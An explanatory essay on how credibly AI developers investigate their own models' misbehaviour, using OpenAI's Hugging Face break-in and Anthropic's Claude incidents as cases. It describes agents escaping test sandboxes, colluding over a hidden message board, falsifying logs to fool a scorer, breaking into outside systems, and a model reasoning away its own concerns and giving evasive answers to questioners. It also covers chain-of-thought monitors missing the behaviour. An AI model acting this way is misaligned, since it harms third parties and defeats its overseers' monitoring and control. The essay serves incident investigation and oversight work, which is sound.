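# Can AI developers credibly investigate misbehaviour by their own models?

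## What makes an investigation believable to outsiders

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in this, the rival developer Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during similar tests. Much of what the public knows about either case comes from the companies' own reports, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), or from outsiders whom the companies let in. The developer usually holds most of the evidence, runs the first investigation and decides what to release. Whether outsiders should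 believe the findings depends partly on the quality of the investigation and partly on arrangements they can judge without seeing the evidence.

The models in these cases worked as agents. Once given a task, they ran commands, read the results and carried on for hours with no person involved between steps. Model misbehaviour is an action by an AI model that its developer or user did not want and that nobody instructed it to take. The term does not imply consciousness or blame. An incident is an occasion, outside a purely simulated test, when misbehaviour caused harm or could have. This includes near misses, whereas the OECD definition quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers only events that led to harm. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, the US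 Congress had passed no law on what counts as an incident or who should investigate one.

### What a developer has to find out

After an incident, a developer needs to know what happened, how far it went, why the model did it, and whether the planned fix works. METR is a US nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models and has investigated incidents at developers since 2026. In July 2026 it published a more detailed list of questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the list includes which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

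The main evidence of what happened is the transcript, the stored record of one model run. It includes the model's actions, the results it received and usually its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts. A victim's own logs provide only part of this record. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reports, but the reasoning behind them was in OpenAI's files. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator also needs documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent could use. They point out that public incident databases, which depend on voluntary reports, usually lack anything as sensitive as a chain of thought.

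To find out how far the misbehaviour went, investigators have to search a very large number of transcripts. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs. That is too many for people to read, so AI models do most of the searching, and they miss things. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked. Outside investigators have the same problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, says the volume of data forced its investigators to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

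The cause of an incident is harder to establish than the facts. A harmful action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly come up with benign explanations. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into system factors (training data, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (an unclear task, a faulty tool, a hostile web page) and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. One incident can have several causes. If an agent follows malicious instructions on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and the failure to screen inputs is a system factor, and different people can fix each.

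Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, so *Model Incrimination* relies on separate experiments that support the same explanation. It tests a two-step method in six practice environments built so that models behave badly in them. Researchers read the chain of thought for hypotheses about the cause, then test those hypotheses by changing the environment. Anthropic used similar methods. Its staff cut an incident transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence in front of the model, ran the model again from there and counted how often it still took the harmful action. They also questioned the model partway through the transcript and examined its internal activations. Each of these methods has a weakness. Models do not always write down everything that affects their actions, the wording of a question changes the answer, and an edited transcript never quite reproduces the original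 conditions.

These weaknesses led Anthropic to get an important point wrong. In July it attributed the attacks largely to Claude's belief that its targets were simulated, which is what Claude mostly wrote in its chain of thought. After the experiments, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The error doesn't imply bad faith, since the company had a week and relied on the evidence that was easiest to read.

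To test a fix, a developer checks whether the new safeguards would have stopped the original incident. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads chains of thought after the event, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because it treated as true the model's written claim that the environment was a simulation. A developer that tested only the live monitors could have published a reassuring result that was accurate but incomplete.

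### Who does the investigating

Internal investigations are fast, and the staff who carry them out know the systems. Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, had identified three incidents by the next day and published on 30 July.

In a commissioned investigation, the organisation chooses outsiders to do the work and agrees terms of access with them. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the Hugging Face attack in this way over six days at OpenAI's premises. They called their investigation independent, and it was in the sense that they formed their own view of the transcripts, but they negotiated the terms of their access to those transcripts with OpenAI.

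In a statutory investigation, a public body uses legal powers to demand evidence and publish findings. The usual American model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The United States has no equivalent for AI. In a September 2026 article reported by Common Dreams in *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

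### Being right and being believed

In August 2026 Anthropic told members of Congress that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the three Claude incidents. Casar (2026), a House member who had asked for the logs and not received them, replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate while you withhold the logs".

The assertion may well have been correct. Anthropic tested it and found that one released model's anti-hacking filters would have blocked all three incidents, though another safeguard would have blocked only two. Casar's objection still holds. An investigation is accurate if its findings match the facts, and credible if people who cannot see the facts have good reason to accept the findings. A company's investigation can be accurate without being credible. A well-designed inquiry can also be credible and still reach a wrong answer.

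Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. The numbers are purely illustrative and describe no real developer. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that an incident is serious. Suppose also that the developer would call it minor in 95% of minor cases and in 80% of serious ones, whether because it shades the truth, searches in the wrong place or reads ambiguous evidence kindly. Out of 1,000 such incidents, 800 are minor and 200 serious. The developer says "minor" about 760 of the first group and 160 of the second. Someone who hears "minor" is therefore looking at one of 920 incidents, of which 160 are serious:

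160 / (160 + 760) ≈ 17%

The announcement has moved the outsider from 20% to about 17%, which is hardly worth the press release. Now take an investigator who is no better at recognising minor incidents but would say "minor" in only 10% of serious cases. That makes 20 serious incidents among 780:

20 / (20 + 760) ≈ 2.6%

Two investigators can describe their findings with the same word, and in most cases both can be right. Whether outsiders believe either of them depends on what that investigator would have said if the facts had been bad.

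Outsiders can learn very little from a developer's good record if most of the incidents were minor. The developer in this example gives the right verdict on 800 of 1,000 incidents, but it would be right just as often if it called every incident minor without investigating.

When this same developer admits that an incident is serious, the outsider's estimate that it is serious rises from 20% to 50%, because the developer says "serious" about 40 serious incidents and 40 minor ones. A company that rarely reports bad news about itself is worth listening to when it does. This is a reason to give some weight to Anthropic's withdrawal of its first reading, even though Anthropic also did the second analysis.

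### Six questions to ask of any investigation

Outsiders can examine how an investigation is set up, which affects how likely an unwelcome finding is to come out, but nobody can observe what the investigator would have said if the facts had been different.

1. Who opens the investigation? If only the developer can, then whatever it fails to notice, or prefers to leave alone, never reaches an investigator. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then the earliest of the three incidents it first reported was about three months old, and the fourth, which it found later, dated from January. Casar saw nothing to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. To Anthropic's credit, it went looking when the two victims it first managed to reach had noticed nothing.

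2. Who sets the scope? Scope means the dates, questions and systems that an investigator may examine. OpenAI defined the dates for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, summarised the report under the same title and listed what the agreement left out: the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The outsiders could say a good deal about what the agents did and why, and almost nothing about how far the damage went or whether the remedy would work. Scope can undo an honest investigator. Suppose the careful one in the example works under terms that put the damning facts out of reach in half of the serious cases, and calls those incidents minor as often as it does truly minor ones. It now says "minor" about 105 serious incidents instead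 of 20, and an outsider who hears the word should put the chance of a serious incident at about 12%.

3. Who controls the evidence? An investigator cannot find what is missing from the files it receives. OpenAI gave the METR team about 1,300 transcripts in the end. The team had complained of gaps in an earlier set, and OpenAI invited it back and supplied a fuller one. That was good conduct, but the repair depended on OpenAI's willingness to make it. The Decoder reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to a developer's staff and systems similar to an employee's, comes closer to this than a visitor with a folder of transcripts.

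4. Who pays the investigator, and who can dismiss it? A conflict of interest exists when the investigator gains or loses according to what it finds. Economists have measured the effect in auditors whom polluting factories hired and paid. METR takes no payment from developers for such work, although it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to run its analysis. Money is only part of the problem. In a footnote, METR says that it depends on good working relationships with companies, that it was aware its report might put developers off inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Few investigators are this frank about the pressure, and the footnote is good evidence that refusing a fee does not remove it.

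5. Who decides what the public sees? A redaction right is the investigated organisation's agreed power to remove material from a report before publication. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, where the private version had more than a hundred. METR's protection was a statement on the first page that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing further that was important to the conclusions. A reader then at least knows whether something important is missing, though not what it is.

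6. Who can compel a remedy? An investigator may establish exactly what went wrong and then have to rely on publicity or on the developer's goodwill. Casar asked Anthropic whether it would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished its review, but a letter from one congressman cannot make a company do so. Power of this kind has an awkward side effect. The more a bad finding can cost a developer, the more reason it has to narrow the scope or hold back transcripts, so a body that can order a remedy also needs the power to demand the evidence.

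## OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof of the break-in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that stop its public models from hacking. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

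Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found afterwards that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Agents that got stuck discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal service meant for installing software. They also got onto the internet. According to Greenblatt and the two METR staff members who investigated with him, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

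The agents got in using Hugging Face login credentials that had been exposed on the internet. One agent found them on 10 July and posted them for the others. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In the technical report that accompanied its post of 26 August, OpenAI counted 41 affected servers and four private code repositories that the agents had downloaded. Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents on 13 July.

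The agents did all this because they misunderstood how they would be scored. Within hours they had worked out the correct flags by an unintended shortcut, but they had concluded from the research paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have wanted information about this scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

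### Who noticed first

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on the company's research systems, which they traced to an ExploitGym run. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already cancelled. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on 21 July. Nine days had passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had sent them.

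In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence follows a description of the break-in at Hugging Face, so most readers would think OpenAI had detected that break-in itself. But according to the technical report, the alert concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. Without that second intrusion, it might have taken longer to make the connection.

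OpenAI also had earlier warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI's staff had failed to notice the agents' message board for weeks, but OpenAI disclosed later that month that some of them had noticed it. The first message dates from 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

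A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service they were using to communicate. The security team found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. The team rebuilt it, accidentally erasing the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not yet know that the board existed or understand what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, ten days after the on-call staff had identified the board, and the agents had a new one running within about a day.

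So the monitoring worked at least once, but people then made the wrong decision. An outside investigator would want to know who made it, what they knew and why nobody passed the information on. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine any of this.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI was under some pressure to let outsiders investigate. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI was promising a review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that a day later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR and Redwood on 29 July. The investigators were Greenblatt, Hjalmar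 Wijk and Ajeya Cotra.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. Six came from the list METR had published the day before, and OpenAI asked for the one about ExploitGym. That question is reasonable, since a test full of impossible tasks strongly encourages agents to cheat, but it is also the one most likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

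The agreement left out the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. It also left out three subjects on METR's list: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

OpenAI set the dates at 26 June to 13 July because an agent first gained administrator control of the software service on the first date and the final serious attack on Hugging Face took place on the last. These dates are sensible for an inquiry into what happened to Hugging Face, but they leave out the message board's first six weeks and the week after 13 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

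The original plan allowed two days on site. The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the visit. The complete archive of the message board arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited it back for 5 and 6 August. During that visit, to measure what they were missing, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack from the archive and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agent for three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

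OpenAI then offered a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, with about 1,200 more transcripts it had found with a simple search for agents using the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team now drew 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and found a likely author for nearly all the rest.

Other investigators could copy this method. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, but it could use one set of records to test whether another was complete. However, OpenAI supplied both sets, and it copied the message archive on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the systems that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the archive in any important way, but they cannot rule it out, because their investigation did not cover what happened on those systems after 13 July. That limit therefore weakened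 the evidence even on questions the investigation did cover.

The team also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, whom it found forthcoming.

### What the investigators found

The agents were much better organised than OpenAI's first announcement had suggested. One of them gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of these. Some sought out agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the rest something about the scorer. The investigators believe the group reached several results that no single agent could have reached alone.

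Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many wrote in their chain of thought that this was outside their task or wrong. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused. The team found between three and six transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

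The investigators also found that agents had falsified the log in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. In the reasoning they read, the agents' purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, and there was very little about deceiving people. Still, a human investigator would read these same logs, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

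The team learned only on its third visit that the tampering had succeeded. If OpenAI had kept to the planned two days, the public would have received an outside report that missed one of the most alarming things the agents did. Two days with a partial set of documents would have been enough to cause that omission, even if everyone had acted in good faith.

The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. On 21 July OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. METR and Redwood found that most agents already had their answers and were targeting the scorer. The difference matters for preventing another attack. A developer can respond to the theft of answers by hiding them better, but these agents were trying to defeat the system that judged them, and they kept trying for days. OpenAI allowed this finding to be published, although it makes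 the models look worse than the company's first explanation did.

### Two weaknesses in the evidence

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single model, an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. The investigators could not use this model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. Disabling a model that has broken into another company's servers is a sensible precaution, but it also removes the best means of finding out why the model did it.

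The METR team therefore could not rerun transcripts with altered evidence, as Anthropic's staff had done. Its account of the agents' motives comes mainly from what the agents wrote, the same kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. But the team had a lot of it, from hundreds of agents that wrote similar things, and it fits what the agents did. I think this is good evidence of what they were trying to achieve.

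 It says less about why this model behaved this way when some other model might have stopped.

The second weakness is that the AI agents that did most of the team's reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on. The investigators write that they cannot rule out that the model lied to them or deliberately misled them, and that they might not have noticed.

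The team did notice more obvious faults. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second agent to check the write-up, it suggested that the first agent might have been too harsh, because the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board.

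These faults affect some findings more than others. When the model reports that an agent did something bad, it can cite a passage that a person can check. A report of almost nothing gives the investigators no such passage, so they must trust that the model's search was thorough. The finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving humans depends on that trust, and an early search for deception had already missed the tampered logs. It therefore deserves less confidence than the count of agents that joined the attack.

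Using a different model would have helped. Hugging Face analysed its side of the attack with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, after safety filters on commercial models had blocked the attack data. (OpenAI lifted the equivalent filters for METR.) A developer could let investigators run an unrelated downloadable model on the developer's own machines, so that no transcripts leave the company, and compare its conclusions with those of the developer's model.

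### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR and Redwood. It had given four rounds of comments on their drafts, and its report drew on their work. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. The two accounts agree on the main course of the attack, but OpenAI's also covers much that METR and Redwood could not.

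| Subject | Greenblatt and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Examined, from about 1,300 transcripts | Examined, with a detailed technical account |
| Origins in training | Out of scope | Cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run |
| Safeguards | Out of scope | Chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests |
| Warnings from May onwards | Out of scope, apart from some events after 26 June | Several missed; review continuing |
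| Intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July | Out of scope | Described more briefly |
| Planned fixes | Out of scope | Set out at length |

For most of the table, the public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, not as an investigator reporting to the public.

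OpenAI disclosed that staff had seen the message board in May and had let the run continue on 27 June. It did not have to disclose either fact, and doing so was plainly against its interest, which is a reason to believe both. OpenAI writes in its post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report of the same day it uses the more guarded "could".

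OpenAI's claims about safeguards call for more caution. It tested its current chain-of-thought monitors on the incident and concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the test may overstate how well they work. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June somebody who received one left the agents running despite understanding roughly what was going on.

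One of the new rules addresses this by requiring staff to pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the rule had existed in June and that alert had counted as severe, the run should have stopped. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and began to require chain-of-thought monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. These changes are substantial and, by OpenAI's account, expensive. No outsider has published an assessment of whether they are enough.

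### Was it independent?

Some readers refused to call the METR and Redwood report independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, supplied the documents and kept the right to remove text, and it could decline to invite the same people next time. It still got credit for an outside investigation. The "independent" label did spread, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) used it on the day of publication.

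The investigators partly concede the point about future access, writing that it "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Nothing in the findings suggests that they softened the facts. Changes in emphasis are harder for readers to judge, because they can't see whether an earlier draft put the most worrying point first.

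The main reply to the critics is that OpenAI had no duty to admit anyone. It could have published only its own report, but it let three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, brought them back twice when they said the evidence was incomplete, and let them run its models ten times as fast. If OpenAI had wanted a whitewash, it would have had an easy excuse to stop after the second day. Given the three visits, it seems unlikely that OpenAI was trying to hide the attack on Hugging Face.

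A harsher criticism is that METR should have walked out, but its choice to stay and list the exclusions openly seems the better one, provided that people read the list. The case for leaving is that once the team knew the agents had been communicating since May, it should have insisted on seeing how that began, and withdrawn in public if OpenAI refused. The team did have some leverage, since OpenAI had already announced METR's involvement. But if the team had left, the public would not have learned most of what it knows about the agents' cooperation, and might not have learned about the tampering. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it is no evidence that OpenAI has the problem under control.

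OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for many of the redactions. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects the idea that commercial secrets justify limiting inspectors' access. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers have secrets too. Her comparison supports giving investigators wider access, but it leaves open how much of what they see they should be free to publish. Some of METR's redactions concerned how OpenAI trains its models, which competitors would want to know.

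Leaving any wider pattern out of scope is harder to defend on those grounds. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale, but mentioned a few accounts that its models had accessed during other tests. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar incidents, and that the company had refused to answer. METR's team spent six days in OpenAI's offices that summer, under terms that excluded the question of similar incidents.

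## Anthropic's reports on Claude and their revision

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents among its own models in July, and over the next six weeks it twice changed its account of what it found.

The three break-ins that Anthropic reported on 30 July happened during hacking tests built by a contractor, Irregular. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

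In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and one, at a security company, leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into the company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

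Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. It also pointed out that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, had stopped once it recognised a real company. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) relayed the explanation that the tests had been online because of a misunderstanding with the testing partner.

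The July report included facts that fitted this judgement badly, so a careful reader could have doubted Anthropic's conclusion from the report alone. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but had then reasoned its way out of that concern. Anthropic quoted the passage and conceded that the lengths the model had gone to fell short of ideal behaviour.

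### From operational failure to misalignment

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed that Mythos 5 had also acted against real people during one of AISI's tests. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's explanation relied heavily on a false statement in the prompt, so it could not easily account for this case.

By the end of the month, Anthropic had revised its explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it still blamed the tests' design and their poor containment and monitoring, but it also named two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it did not yet know how far the models had understood that they were on the real internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated the following day,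 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in earlier assessments, and cited the recent incidents as the reason. Anthropic released this successor to Mythos 5 eight days before it published its full analysis of what Mythos 5 had done.

That analysis came out on 9 September. Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and said the incidents reflected two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working at the task even when this could cause harm.

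It also reported the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable in January. The model tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic found this case in August, when gathering transcripts for METR's investigation led it to notice a set that its July search had missed.

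Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing as severe. It was much better than the July search, but finding four known incidents again is a fairly easy test, since its designers already knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic could have learned more by planting unfamiliar examples and counting how many the search caught.

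### Testing why Mythos 5 acted

The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions, and Anthropic published the transcript. There were broadly two possible explanations. Mythos 5 might have been honestly mistaken about where it was, in which case better evidence should have stopped it. Or it might have adopted that belief for convenience, in which case better evidence would change what it wrote more than what it did.

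The chain of thought supports the explanation that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. After the model reached the internet, its reasoning treated what it saw as simulated in 72% of actions and did not address whether it was real in another 27%. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic found only three places where the model clearly called something real.

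A person or software monitor that takes this reasoning at face value will reach the same conclusion Anthropic did in July. The monitor that would have missed this incident flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. Another reason for caution is that some training runs accidentally trained on models' chains of thought, as Anthropic disclosed in its August post. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The post did not name the models concerned.

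To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, compared with about 1% in the original reasoning. So the model was able to recognise a real system, but something about the run hindered it.

The gap probably overstates the bias, however. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model mentioned the subject only when it came up. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. If the organisers of an exercise say that everything is simulated, it is reasonable to assume that a realistic website is fake. That assumption should become less reasonable after several hundred realistic websites, but a comparison in which the copies had read the prompt would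 have been more informative.

Anthropic's staff also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated throughout this period, so an unbiased reader should have become more likely to acknowledge the possibility.

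Other answers looked evasive. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

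Even well-worded follow-up questions can mislead, because the model writes its answer in response to a new message, and that answer may have little to do with what caused the original action. In the Mythos 5 results, for example, the run was long enough that the system periodically replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary. After the second replacement, the rate at which the model acknowledged harm jumped from near zero to about 40%, although nothing outside the model had changed. Presumably the summary left out some of the reasoning that had reassured the model.

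Re-running the model with altered evidence avoids some of these problems because it measures actions. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

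This is the most damaging result in the September report, and it holds whether or not models have beliefs. If a model goes ahead about as often when it writes that the target may be real as when it doesn't, mistaken belief can't be the main reason it goes ahead. A careful person would have stopped once they thought the target might be real. Certainty did make a difference. When Anthropic inserted a line stating flatly that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

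The re-runs were also limited, because they covered only a few steps at a time and started from a transcript in which the model had already begun a course of action. Anthropic tested how much this mattered by inserting a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Some of the apparent recklessness may therefore be a tendency to continue what it had already started. That is hardly better for the developer, since an agent on a long task is nearly always continuing earlier work.

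Finally, Anthropic examined activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool describes them in ordinary English. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote about a simulation (19%), the description suggested that the environment was real. A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a particular word. Activations matched words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions where the model was calling its environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text.

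These results point the same way as the others, but I would not put much weight on them, and Anthropic calls them inconclusive. The first tool's output is sometimes made up. It described some of Mythos 5's answers as building a justification for continuing, which is less incriminating than it sounds because the visible text of those answers was an argument for continuing.

Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is surprising because the same report had to correct an excessive trust in the chain of thought. The re-runs seem to be better evidence in this case because they compare the same model under different conditions, so a consistent error by the AI graders would largely cancel out. Even so, none of the methods showed that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was dishonest,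 and Anthropic does not claim that it knew.

### The other models

The same methods gave different answers for the other models, which is some reassurance that they measure something. Opus 4.7 did not think its target was simulated, and said the company was real 89% of the time when asked. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, and its fault was that it hardly ever asked whether it had permission. Further proof that the company was real barely changed its behaviour, but a notice denying permission cut how often it acted against the target from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction cut this to zero.

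The internal research model had supplied one of July's more hopeful findings by stopping of its own accord. When Anthropic re-ran it from the moment when it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. How bad this is depends on something nobody has measured. If each stretch of ten actions were a fresh chance to stop, the probability of stopping within 300 actions would be

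1 − 0.945³⁰ ≈ 82%

If the model tended to repeat its last decision, it might never stop. Either way, the July report had treated a fairly lucky outcome as a sign of progress.

The same model did better when Anthropic added an instruction that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times and could not. A working exit might well have prevented both incidents, so the July explanation was partly right: operational failures did contribute, and fixing them would help. Its mistake was to use those failures to explain what the models did next.

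### Replication and the missing root cause

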